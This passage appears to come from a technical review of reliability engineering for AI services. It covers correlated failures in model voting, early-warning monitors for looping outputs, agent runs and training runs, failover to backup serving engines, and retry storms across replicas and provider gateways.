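The estimates assume that 80% of requests concern substances with several statements. Their ranges reflect different starting assumptions and leave out sampling error.

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 single-model failures, so it protected well against the weakest model's failures. It did not clearly beat the best model, which had no failures. Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing a vote with the best single model rather than the average. That advice is fair, but an operator has to know beforehand which model is best. An operator who had chosen Qwen for its low cost would have benefited greatly from the vote.

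The evidence about correlation is thin. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together on about three runs, and they never did. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three, and with only seven substances, the two sets would have no substance in common four times in seven by chance. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between nine and 267, because ten readings of the same page are hardly ten independent tests. When they counted substances instead of runs, the estimate for the best model widened to 0.4–34%, and the range they predicted for the vote, based on the single models' results, became 5–41%. That sample is too small to show whether the vote or the best model is better. They also chose the substances for convenience, and the models may have known some of the classifications from training instead of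 reading them off the page.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the program that merges the answers failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. They also used a beta-factor model to vary the share of failures with a common cause, and found little effect. That finding is somewhat doubtful because their formula bases shared failures on the failure rate of the best model, which is close to zero here. It therefore leaves out errors that only the two weaker models share, even though two matching errors are enough to make a three-model vote wrong.

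### Different models, same corrupted evidence

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulates what happens when the evidence is wrong, whereas every model in the chemical study received a correct page. In the simulation, three reviewers decide whether to allow a risky action, such as deleting a database, and two approvals are enough to allow it. A fault corrupts one source of evidence.

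| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same corrupted source | 97.3% |
| Different models | Same corrupted source | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate sources | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate sources | 6.7% |

He and Yu programmed these faults into a simulation that ran no language models. Each simulated reviewer that saw corrupted evidence was misled with a fixed probability, regardless of the model name assigned to it. For one type of fault that probability was 94%, so at least two of three reviewers would be misled in about 99% of cases. The similarity between the first two rows is therefore an assumption of the simulation, not evidence about real models. A careful real model might, for example, notice that a report is out of date. The low rate for one model with separate sources also assumes that the model has no blind spot of its own.

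He and Yu's reasoning is still useful. They count the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. If three of five reviewers read the same cached data and three approvals suffice, that number is one. Adding reviewers without raising the threshold can't increase it. Reviewers disagreed in 91% of the faulty cases when they used separate sources, compared with 26% when they shared a source, so using separate sources could also help reveal faults through disagreement.

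He and Yu have specified a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models. In one task, a monitoring service reports that a database is idle, while network traffic and the database's own status show that it is busy. Running all four combinations from the table on such tasks would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the evidence.

### Hard questions, shared training and shared inputs

Some joint failures happen because the question is hard for everyone. In the Hanabi experiment, differences in difficulty alone would make three copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independence predicts. Beaumaster and Schrater found that people also fail together. In a large set of images labelled by thousands of people, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independent labellers would be. Replacing the model helps only partly in such cases, and a human reviewer may struggle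 with the same inputs. It seems safer to recognise hard requests and either refuse them or give them more time and better evidence.

Shared training also causes errors that are specific to a model. After allowing for difficulty, three copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, while GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 showed no such excess. Mixing the Claude models removed the excess. Another copy of the same model doesn't protect against these errors, so the natural remedy is a backup from another model family. Kim and colleagues found matching errors across companies, which suggests that this remedy is imperfect. However, their measure can't separate the effect of similar training from that of tempting wrong answers.

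Shared inputs can mislead models that have nothing else in common. The best evidence for this comes from a forecasting tournament among people. Participants who had received the same training were no more likely to err together than those with different training, but members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have caused the difference. If the finding does apply to AI models, a second model that reads the same search index adds little, and an operator would do better to spend the money on a second source.

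### The same question at different times

All of these experiments count failures on the same question, regardless of when each model answers it. A fallback plan, however, depends on how many failures happen at the same time. Models that make quite different errors still fail together if they share a data centre and it goes down. Conversely, replicas that fail on the same inputs may cause no sudden incident. If every replica gets the same 0.1% of requests wrong and the fleet answers 10,000 requests a minute, it gives ten wrong answers a minute from its first day. A monitor that detects rises in the failure rate does not raise an alert, because the rate is constant.

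A weakness shared by every replica causes an incident when traffic shifts towards the inputs that trigger it, for example when a large supplier adopts a new invoice format that they all misread. Measured error correlations help an operator estimate how many of those invoices a second model would read correctly, but not how often such shifts occur or how much time there is before the first wrong payment.

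A server error affecting one model can also combine with another model's mistake, which caused the only failed vote in the chemical study. One of the three server errors had removed Gemini from that run, so GPT-5-mini and Qwen had to agree on every statement, and Qwen left one out. Qwen left out a statement in 30 of its 70 runs on these substances, so during a longer Gemini outage the vote would fail in about 43% of runs, while GPT-5-mini alone had made no errors. A voting service needs a separate rule for when one of its models is down, and here it would have been better to stop voting and use the best model.

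## Experiments on warning before an AI failure

Every detector described so far raises its alarm after the fault has begun, so at best the detection delay is short. But some failures develop over the course of a single answer or task, and a monitor that reads the work in progress might raise the alarm before the failure occurs. The detection delay would then be negative, and an operator would have some lead time even if the harm began at the same time as the failure.

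### Detection and early warning

Researchers often score monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, point out that this measure ignores when the alarm comes. They studied loops, in which a language model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit of 4,096 tokens. They defined the onset as the first token of the first loop, before a reader could notice any repetition. A language model marked the onset in each looping response, and people checked the marked onsets in the test set.

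The scoring has three steps:

1. On a separate set of healthy responses, find the lowest alarm threshold at which no more than 5% of them raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor with that threshold on the test responses and note the first alarm in each.
3. Count how many loops raise an alarm at all and how many of those alarms come before the onset, and measure the distance between alarm and onset.

A trivial rule shows why the third step matters. An alarm that goes off whenever a response reaches the length limit catches every loop and has an AUROC of about 0.999, but it goes off only at the end of the response, typically 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop starts.

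The more serious monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the language model's internal activations as the model generates text. De Negri and colleagues trained them to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset. The chance level in the table comes from random alarms held to the same limit on false alarms, since some random alarms are early by luck.

| Model | Loops caught | Caught before the onset | Chance level | Median first alarm |
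|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages before the onset cover only the loops that the probe caught, and 5–6% of healthy responses raised a false alarm. Although its detection was near-perfect, the probe gave a useful but unreliable early warning on two models and very little warning on the third. A more elaborate probe, which needs a second pass through part of the model, reached 39% on Mistral. Among 27 probes for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by how much of the text just before the onset they flagged, so AUROC was not much help in choosing a probe for early warning.

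Response length may partly explain even the good results. On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually starts after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can give early warning partly by reacting to long responses. On prompts from sources outside the training data, the Llama probe still caught almost every loop, but only 20% of its alarms came before the loop began.

The lead time is also short. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, 137 to 172 tokens take about three seconds, which is enough for software to stop the response but not for a person to read an alert. The Mistral alarm comes about two seconds late, but the loop would otherwise run for another minute or more, so stopping it then still avoids about 97% of the wasted text. If the response had turned harmful instead, the same delay would show the user about a hundred harmful tokens, unless the service held back the text for a few seconds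 before displaying it.

### Learning from recorded runs

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, which should leave more time. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a monitor on about 62,000 recorded agent runs from four benchmarks. The agents worked on websites (WebArena), handled customer service (τ²-Bench), applied prepared skills to varied tasks (SkillsBench) and used a command line (TerminalBench).

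After each step, PrefixGuard turns the agent's action and the tool's response into a fixed record and matches it to a small set of learned event types. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events, then updates the probability of failure. Depending on the version, this is the probability that the run will fail within a set number of steps or that it will fail at all. Training requires only the final outcome of each run, and scoring doesn't use a language model. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would exceed it.

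| Benchmark (mean steps per run) | Failure predicted | False alarms | Failures caught | Average lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (9.3) | Within three steps | 7% | 51% | 0.3 |
| | At any time | 9% | 66% | 4 |
| τ²-Bench (15.5) | Within three steps | 12% | Nearly 100% | 3 |
| | At any time | 11% | 88% | 9 |
| SkillsBench (32.4) | Within three steps | 9% | 74% | 2 |
| | At any time | 10% | 70% | 18 |
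| TerminalBench (36.9) | Within three steps | 10% | 96% | 8 |
| | At any time | 11% | 88% | 23 |

The lead times in steps are approximate. Huang and colleagues report lead time as a share of each run, counting missed failures as zero, and the table gives that share multiplied by the mean run length.

A standard method for finding anomalies in logs caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks, with false-alarm rates of 7–10%. By that measure, it beat the version of PrefixGuard that predicts failure at any time. But its alarms came only one or two steps before the end of the run, when almost nothing could still be saved.

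PrefixGuard's own lead times have a related problem, because they are measured from the alarm to the end of the run, not to the mistake that spoiled it. In one recorded retail task, the agent tried to process a return before an exchange that mattered more to the customer, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. An alarm one step later would count as early if the run continued for another five steps, even though the exchange was already lost.

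PrefixGuard's early warnings may also come partly from recognising difficult tasks. For the failures it caught in the "at any time" version, an average of 61–80% of the run remained at the first alarm. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, in other runs, so the network could learn which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

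False alarms would be a bigger problem in production than on these benchmarks, where between a third and three quarters of runs fail. If 2% of 1,000 tasks failed and PrefixGuard's detection and false-alarm rates were the same as on τ²-Bench, it would raise about 18 correct alarms and 106 false ones. Switching every flagged task to a resource-intensive fallback would then make little sense, but a simpler response, such as asking for confirmation before the next payment, might still be worthwhile.

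### How late the evidence appears

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied where in a run signs of failure appear. They used three sets of conversations (customer support, appointment booking and requests for charity donations) and two sets of agent runs (using apps and doing household tasks in a text-based world). Three language models read each failed run in full and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. Only 5–11% of turns got a high rating, and the first came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the run. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

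If that pattern also holds for the PrefixGuard benchmarks, many of PrefixGuard's alarms come before any strong evidence of failure. Those alarms would then be predictions based more on the difficulty of the task than on anything the agent did.

Like PrefixGuard, the monitor that Baidya and colleagues built learns from final outcomes alone. It combines two predictions:

- One part learns to predict the final outcome from every partial run. It tends to react early but is less accurate.
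- The other learns which turns matter, by giving each turn a weight and a risk score and fitting the weighted sum to the outcome. A further network learns to estimate the weights without seeing later turns. This signal usually rises later but is more accurate.

With a simple threshold, the combination raised the best accuracy on customer-support conversations from 70% to 81%. A separate stopping rule decides when to raise the alarm. Its objective is

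α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay,

and an operator can change α without retraining, for example to get earlier alarms during a risky period. With this rule, the best accuracy on the five datasets ranged from 78% to 94%.

These accuracies are hard to compare with the PrefixGuard results. They weight false alarms and missed failures equally, and they come from whichever setting was most accurate, regardless of how late its alarms came. The main comparison combines accuracy with the timing of the alarm as a share of the run, so it doesn't include a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold or the number of steps between alarm and failure.

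The study's monitor took 34–112 milliseconds per decision, while GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds to judge the same partial runs. The loop probes had a three-second lead, so a monitor as slow as GPT-5.2 would have used up all of it before raising an alarm.

### Monitors fitted to healthy runs

Both of these monitors need many recorded failures, which an operator may not have for a new service. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) fits a monitor to healthy runs only. After each step, the monitor records the content of the agent's output, how uncertain the model was about its words, and details such as the tool used and any error. A small network predicts the next record, and a CUSUM score adds up the prediction errors that exceed the normal level. The score rises quickly when the agent behaves unlike the healthy runs.

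Dubey collected 2,823 runs, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted faults in many of them. The share caught depended heavily on the type of fault, as these ranges over nine sets of real runs show:

- 48–100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself
- 17–100% of runs with a series of tool errors
- 0–20% of runs in which the agent received the wrong document

An added channel that checks the content of tool results roughly doubled the detection of corrupted content, to just under 60%.

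The best-known figure for lead time, an average of 4.6 steps, comes from a simulation in which Dubey generated the step records directly, without a language model. In the real runs he plots, the alarm comes one step after the planted fault, so it detects the fault quickly but does not give early warning.

He also applied the monitor to runs collected by another team. Of the 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, and only 7% continued for nine or more. The monitor caught about half of the long ones and none of the shortest, and its overall detection rate was 5%. CUSUM needs several steps to accumulate evidence, and most of these runs ended before then.

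Fitting to healthy runs also ties the monitor to one version of the service. A monitor fitted to Qwen 2.5 raised false alarms on 75% of healthy Llama 3.1 runs and ranked failing runs no better than chance. After being refitted to healthy Llama runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. Fitting takes less than two seconds, but the operator must first collect healthy runs from the new model. This is hard during a staged rollout, when the operator most needs a monitor and has the fewest runs confirmed as healthy.

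### Going back to a checkpoint

Dubey's system can also rerun an agent from an earlier step. In the main test, it returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Rerunning them without a hint fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check it had failed, but not the correct value, fixed 45%. Across all 120 tasks, success rose from 52% to 73%, and the repair broke no correct runs.

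But ordinary code, not the CUSUM monitor, had flagged those 55 runs. It recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. In a direct comparison, these checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. On later tasks that Dubey had not used to write the checks, they caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm. The checks work only where code can recalculate the answer, and only after the agent has finished it. There is still time for repair because the service withholds the answer until it passes.

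In a test with 25 live runs and five kinds of planted fault, the CUSUM monitor did trigger the retries, but they fixed only runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal (four out of five). If a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result. This suggests that retries would help little with common-cause failures, since every replica would return to its checkpoint and call the same tool again. The alarm was still useful for ending runs early. Agents caught in a loop stopped after ten steps instead of thirty.

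### Failing training runs

Training runs last much longer. *Tea Leaves*, a benchmark of real training logs, includes a test of whether a failing run could be stopped in time. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy runs. They then gave each monitor a stretch of the log that covered 10% of the planned training budget and ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the budget before the failure.

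| Monitor | AUROC at 2% | AUROC at 5% | AUROC at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN, a curve-fitting method | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For a planned ten-day run, these leads are about 5, 12 and 24 hours. That is plenty of time to react, but the warnings are poor. Even at the shortest lead, the best monitors rank a failing run above a healthy one only about three times in four, and large language models do barely better than decision trees.

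In a second test, each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. False alarms were limited to one per five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41% of failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues excluded it because they had used the same quantity to label 38 of the failures.

Stopping runs automatically on such alarms would usually waste more compute than it saves. The decision trees saved an average of 20% of the budget per failing run but lost 17% per healthy run through false alarms. The savings exceed the losses only if more than about 46% of runs fail. If one run in ten fails, stopping on every alarm wastes nearly eight times as much compute as it saves. Saving a checkpoint and having someone look at the run would waste less.

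### Seconds, minutes and hours

The five studies measure lead in tokens, steps or shares of a budget, so converting it into clock time requires an assumed speed.

| Warning | Lead | Assumed speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop probes on Apertus and Llama | 137–172 tokens | 50 tokens a second | About 3 seconds |
| PrefixGuard, failure within three steps | 0.3–8 steps | 10 seconds a step | 3–83 seconds |
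| PrefixGuard, failure at any time | 4–23 steps | 10 seconds a step | 40 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Dubey's simulation | 4.6 steps | 10 seconds a step | 46 seconds |
| Training runs | 2–10% of the budget | Ten days a run | 5–24 hours |

On these assumptions, a person who needs five minutes to read an alert and decide what to do would be too late, on average, for everything except the training runs. Only an automatic response could use the other warnings, and only if the switch finishes before the failure. Slower steps would give more time. If each step took a minute, PrefixGuard's longest average lead would grow to 23 minutes.

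### One fault in many replicas

All five studies score each response or run separately. None of them tests a fault that affects many replicas at once, so they don't show whether alarms from different replicas would occur at the same time or how soon an operator would recognise a common cause.

In principle, pooling the alarms could make a weak monitor useful. Suppose a bad release raises the failure rate of a fleet of agents from 2% to 20%. With PrefixGuard's rates on τ²-Bench, the share of runs with an alarm would rise from about 12% to 26%. A pooled CUSUM monitor with one false alarm per 10,000 runs would need about 130 runs to detect the change, compared with 31 if it used the outcome of every run, but it wouldn't have to wait for the runs to finish. If failing tasks take four hours and the typical alarm comes 37% of the way through, as it did for the failures PrefixGuard caught, it could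 detect the fault in a large fleet after about an hour and a half.

This estimate assumes that the monitor reacts to the new fault as it did to the old failures. If it has mostly learned which tasks are difficult, it may miss a fault that also makes easy tasks fail. A monitor fitted to healthy runs might instead raise false alarms, flagging most of the fleet within minutes of a harmless model change. An automatic fallback would then take a working service out of use.

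The studies also don't test a monitor that shares the fault of the model it watches. The loop probes are the most exposed because they read the activations of the same replica, so a corrupted weights file that distorts those activations could spoil both the answers and the probe's score. Baidya and colleagues' monitor uses a separate small language model to read the run, which should protect it from errors in the main model's weights. Dubey found some benefit from combining different kinds of monitor. A Gemini model that judged whole runs caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted inputs, while the CUSUM monitor caught all the corrupted inputs on the same runs.

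Dubey also notes that no monitor can recognise a plausible false number from the record of a run alone. An agent that pays into a wrong but valid bank account takes the same steps as one that pays into the right account, so the monitor would need a second source for the account number.

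## Experiments on switching to a backup

The loop probes gave about three seconds of warning, which helps only if a backup can take over within that time. Researchers measure switching time by killing a healthy replica and timing the takeover. The results range from 3 milliseconds for a small vision model that is already in memory to minutes for a large language model that has to restart.

### Where the time goes

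*Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge* (Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues) divides a failover into four steps: detecting that a server has failed, choosing a backup, loading the model and redirecting the clients. Language models add a fifth step, rebuilding the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far while the model writes an answer. After a crash, another replica has to rebuild this cache for every unfinished request.

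A controller detects a crash by monitoring a regular message, called a heartbeat, from each server. *FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) had servers send a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds and declared a server dead after two missed heartbeats, which took about 65 milliseconds. Gudipaty's group also tested small devices on WiFi, and had to wait longer before declaring a server dead because the network was unreliable. Detection took 1.5 seconds on average, 500 times as long as the 3-millisecond switch to a loaded backup, so a faster switch would have saved almost no time.

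Wu and colleagues redirected clients in about 10 milliseconds. In simulations with thousands of applications, choosing backups took up to four seconds, longer than it takes to load a small model.

Starting a large language model takes much longer. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) restarted four models on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Even with the weights already in the machine's main memory, a restart took 80 to 157 seconds. With one of the two serving engines they tested, they also kept the weights in GPU memory through the crash, which cut restart times from 106 to 157 seconds down to 80 to 92. More than half of the original time therefore went into preparations other than loading weights, such as connecting the GPUs and recording sequences of GPU operations for reuse. *LUMEN* treats reloading the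 weights as the largest part of restart time, but its test machines had slower disks, which may explain the difference.

These restarts also reused programs that the engine had compiled earlier. For DeepSeek V3 on 80 AI processors, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that a restart took 83 seconds with saved programs, but that compiling them from scratch took up to 15 minutes. Its method, which keeps the healthy parts running, took 10 seconds. An operator who rolls back to an old release in an emergency could wait up to 15 minutes for compilation if nobody kept that release's compiled programs.

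Restarts in production were slower than in the laboratory. Saereesitthipitak's team counted 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks in a cluster with about 150 replicas, and the median restart took 3.5 minutes.

### A second engine on the same GPUs

The team, all NVIDIA employees, avoid most of this delay with a shadow engine, a second copy of the serving software that is already prepared and waiting on the same GPUs. A separate process holds the weights, so both engines can read one copy, and that copy survives if the main engine crashes. The shadow then only has to set up an empty key–value cache and register for traffic, which took 4.6 to 6.2 seconds from the moment the main engine was killed. The shadow occupies 4 to 8 GiB per GPU, while the shared weights take up to 124 GiB.

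One test compared the faster switch with an ordinary restart, using two busy replicas that could handle the traffic together but not alone. When the researchers killed one, the other had room for 55 requests at a time and filled up after about 110 seconds, which was the time to harm if harm means requests queueing for space. The shadow took over after 5.8 seconds, and only requests sent right after the failure waited noticeably longer. With an ordinary restart, which took 148 seconds, the median wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds.

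The shadow shares its GPUs, weights and software release with the engine it replaces. If a GPU fails, the operator has to restore a saved copy of the engine on a healthy GPU, and restores of this kind took 22 to 55 seconds in the tests. A request that triggers a software bug could be worse, because the system resends interrupted requests after a switch. The same request could then crash the shadow too, and preparing another shadow takes at least 38 seconds.

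Saereesitthipitak and colleagues estimate that shadows would have saved 79% of the GPU time lost to restarts in their cluster. But their failure count excludes crash loops, in which a replica keeps crashing after each restart. A bad release would often cause crash loops, so the estimate is weak evidence about how much shadows would help with shared software faults.

### Rebuilding unfinished requests

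A large model often runs on a group of GPUs that each hold part of it, so losing one GPU stops the whole group. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated the loss of one of eight H100 GPUs running the model Llama-3.1-70B.

| Recovery method | Time to restore the GPUs' data |
|---|---|
| Recompute the lost cache and reload weights | 22 seconds |
| Copy the cache from a backup in main memory | 0.53 seconds |
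| Also load only the missing weights | 0.12 seconds |

The model continues on seven GPUs with all its weights, so its answers should be as good as before. Standard serving software would drop to four GPUs, and FailSafe handled up to twice as much traffic as that four-GPU setup. However, the 0.12 seconds covers only restoring data. In a separate simulation of throughput, Xu and colleagues assumed ten seconds for each complete reconfiguration.

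LUMEN saves each request's cache on another server, chosen partly for its light load. While a failed server reloads the full model, it also runs a much smaller one that drafts text for an overloaded server that is still working. That server's full model checks and corrects the draft, which speeds up the work without lowering the quality of the answers.

In a test on eight A800 GPUs, each running its own copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers killed one copy. Waiting times took 83 seconds to return to within 5% of normal after an ordinary restart, and 30 seconds with LUMEN. An older method that saves every cache on a fixed neighbour also took 83 seconds, because only 1.7% of the requests in the affected period had lost a cache. The other 98.3% were slow because the surviving copies had more work until the lost capacity was restored.

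### Hot, warm and cold standby

Operators can keep a backup model hot, warm or cold. A hot standby processes every request alongside the main model, a warm standby is loaded but idle, and a cold standby is loaded from disk only after a failure. Wu and colleagues tested warm and cold standbys on small servers near users. These servers rarely have room for a second copy of every model, so the researchers' system, FailLite, can use a smaller model as the backup for a larger one.

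The table shows the results for a family of image classifiers. The full-size model takes 806 MB. The small one takes 158 MB, and its accuracy is 1.9% lower in relative terms.

| Standby | Cost before a failure | Switching time | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Up to twice the computing work | Not measured, should be near zero | None |
| Warm, full size | 806 MB of GPU memory | 9 milliseconds | None |
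| Warm, small | 158 MB of GPU memory | About the same | 1.9% |
| Cold, full size | Disk space | 2.1 seconds | None |
| Cold, small | Disk space | 0.44 seconds | 1.9% |
| Cold, small first and then full size | Disk space | 0.54 seconds | 1.9% until the larger model has loaded |

A cold standby also needs free GPU memory when the failure occurs. These switching times start at the alarm, whereas the shadow engine's times start at the crash, and LUMEN's recovery time runs until waiting times are normal again. The three sets of numbers therefore aren't directly comparable.

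In the main experiment, six servers ran 46 applications, with 20% spare room for backups. FailLite gave warm backups to the more important half and loaded the others from disk, starting with a small version of each. It recovered every application in 0.18 seconds on average and lost 0.6% of accuracy. Full-size warm backups covered only 86% of the applications, and full-size cold backups covered 94%. In a simulation with 10% spare room, FailLite still recovered every application but lost 4.5% of accuracy.

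For image classifiers, this seems like an excellent trade. It's less clear how well this applies to language models. Llama-3.1-70B needs about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than 170 times as much as the largest model in the table. Average accuracy also doesn't show which tasks suffer. A small language model might answer simple questions almost as well as a large one and still fail most long agent tasks.

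Backups can also slow down the applications whose servers they use. When Gudipaty and colleagues moved a model to a server that already ran another, the moved model became 17% slower and the model already there became 10% slower. With a smaller backup, the model already there still slowed by 8%.

### When many replicas fail together

All of these experiments remove a server or GPU, or kill software that was working properly, and then switch to a backup that also works. After a bad release, the backup may have the same fault. A silent failure doesn't stop the heartbeat, so none of these systems would switch to the backup unless another monitor raised an alarm.

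FailLite covers one kind of shared failure, the loss of whole sites. Wu and colleagues simulated 100 servers at ten sites and placed each warm backup at a different site from its main model. Every application recovered until half of the sites had failed. A faulty update could still reach every site, as it could with separate zones.

A single failure can both interrupt a request and destroy its saved cache. In LUMEN, when 16 of 64 simulated workers failed at once, 23.8% of the interrupted requests also lost their saved caches. Placing each cache copy on another worker at random would give the same share, since 15 of the other 63 workers had also failed. If 32 workers failed, the expected share would be 31/63, or 49%. Placing copies in a different failure domain would reduce the share for faults confined to one domain.

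The load on each surviving replica also grows faster than the number of failures. If a fraction *f* of the fleet fails, each survivor receives 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load. Losing one of eight replicas adds 14% to each survivor's load, and losing four doubles it. In the LUMEN tests with ordinary restarts, the average wait for the first piece of an answer was 1.5 seconds after one of eight workers failed and 10.4 seconds after four did. LUMEN reduced the wait after four failures by 83%.

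Spare capacity mattered just as much. With one worker lost and ordinary restarts, raising traffic from 10 to 12 requests a second increased the wait from 1.5 to 26.7 seconds.

Restarting many replicas at once may also take longer than restarting one. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues say that their recovery time doesn't depend on fleet size, because each replica recovers separately. But their saved engines were on a network file system, and fifty replicas reading from it at once would compete for bandwidth. The experiments don't test this because they restart one replica at a time.

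### Retry storms

Overload can continue after the lost replicas return. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the standard example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief disturbance makes answers so slow that clients give up and try again. The service now receives 560 requests a second, half of them retries. This overload causes more retries, which keep the service overloaded after the disturbance ends.

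Bronson and colleagues named this kind of breakdown a metastable failure in 2021. It needs a trigger, such as a traffic spike or a loss of capacity, and a feedback loop that sustains the overload after the trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) quotes their argument that the loop is the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same state. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports a simulation in which a server's queue was still full more than 600 seconds after a short spike, and the server did almost no useful work in that time.

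Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and found 21 probable metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and 21 cases can't show how common such failures are. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Amazon employees call these failures rare but note that the worst ones spread to other services.

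Huang's team also derive a safe level of load. If the feedback loop can multiply the work by at most *w*, the service always recovers by itself as long as

normal load < normal capacity / *w*.

With at most two retries per request, *w* is 3, so the service is certain to recover only if it normally runs below a third of its capacity. Few operators would pay for so many idle GPUs. Most services therefore run in what the paper calls a vulnerable state, in which the service works until a large enough trigger occurs.

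### Losing half the fleet

Suppose 100 replicas can each handle ten requests a second, users send 600 a second, and a fault takes out 50 replicas. The remaining replicas can handle 500 requests a second, so the queue grows by 100 a second. Suppose also that clients give up on a request after ten seconds and retry each failed request up to twice.

In the worst case, the replicas spend all their time on requests whose clients have already given up. Every attempt then fails, and users generate 1,800 attempts a second. When the 50 lost replicas come back, capacity is 1,000 attempts a second, still far too little.

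| Retries per request | Attempts per second if all fail | Load that is always safe with all 100 replicas | When the lost half returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,000 | Recovers |
| One | 1,200 | 500 | Can stay overloaded |
| Two | 1,800 | 333 | Can stay overloaded |

With two retries, the operator would have to admit fewer than 333 new requests a second until the backlog clears, which means turning away about 45% of users even though every replica is healthy. Stopping the retries would also work, if the operator controls the clients. Huang and colleagues found that operators reduced the load in more than half of the incidents, often without knowing how large a reduction was needed.

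A quick switch can prevent a retry storm. Requests that arrive more than 50 seconds after the fault would wait over ten seconds, so the first clients would give up about a minute after the fault. Shadow engines that restored the lost half within six seconds would face a backlog of 600 requests and clear it in 1.5 seconds. An ordinary restart takes 80 to 157 seconds, so it would finish only after retries had begun. The fleet's recovery would then depend on how many retries had built up. With all replicas back, it can handle an average of 1,000/600, or 1.67, attempts per request.

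Rejecting excess requests before a replica starts work on them also prevents the worst case. Each second, the 50 surviving replicas would then receive about 1,110 attempts, including retries, and answer 500 of the 600 requests. The overload would end soon after the other replicas returned.

Retries in different layers multiply. If an agent retries each failed call twice and a gateway behind it does the same, one request can become nine attempts.

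### Routing between providers

Many gateways spread requests across several providers and retry a failed request with another provider. Finn's *Weighted random fallback flattens to uniform under high error rates* describes a common method in which the gateway picks a provider at random according to fixed weights. If that provider fails, the gateway excludes it for that request and picks again from the rest.

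Finn simulated three providers, A, B and C, with weights of 70, 20 and 10, where every attempt fails with the same probability. As that probability rises, successful answers are spread more evenly across the providers. This is because A usually gets the first attempt and is then excluded from the second, and the last provider left gets the request whatever its weight. The last column, calculated from Finn's formula, shows how many attempts per second reach C if users send 1,000 requests a second.

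| Failure rate at each provider | Successful answers from A / B / C | Attempts per second at C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% / 20% / 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 65% / 23% / 12% | 130 |
| 50% | 48% / 30% / 22% | 390 |
| 90% | 36% / 33% / 32% | 850 |

C receives more than eight times as many attempts, whereas an operator who looked only at its share of answers would expect its load to triple at most. Failed attempts may use little of C's capacity if it rejects them at once, but a backup sized for 100 requests a second would break down if they fail after minutes of work.

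The simulation assumes that failures are independent and that C's failure rate stays the same as its load grows. When only A fails, C receives a third of A's traffic, or 333 requests a second. If C can handle only 150 a second, it starts to fail too, and its share moves to B.

Finn's gateway now offers an option that leaves failed providers on the list, which keeps the weights intact. At a 90% failure rate, with at most three attempts per request, C would receive about 270 attempts a second instead of 850. But if A is completely down, 34% of requests (0.7³) would try A three times and fail, even though B and C are healthy. Limiting how many requests C accepts at a time protects it without this drawback, as long as the gateway refuses the excess immediately instead of queueing it.

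## Studies of many production incidents

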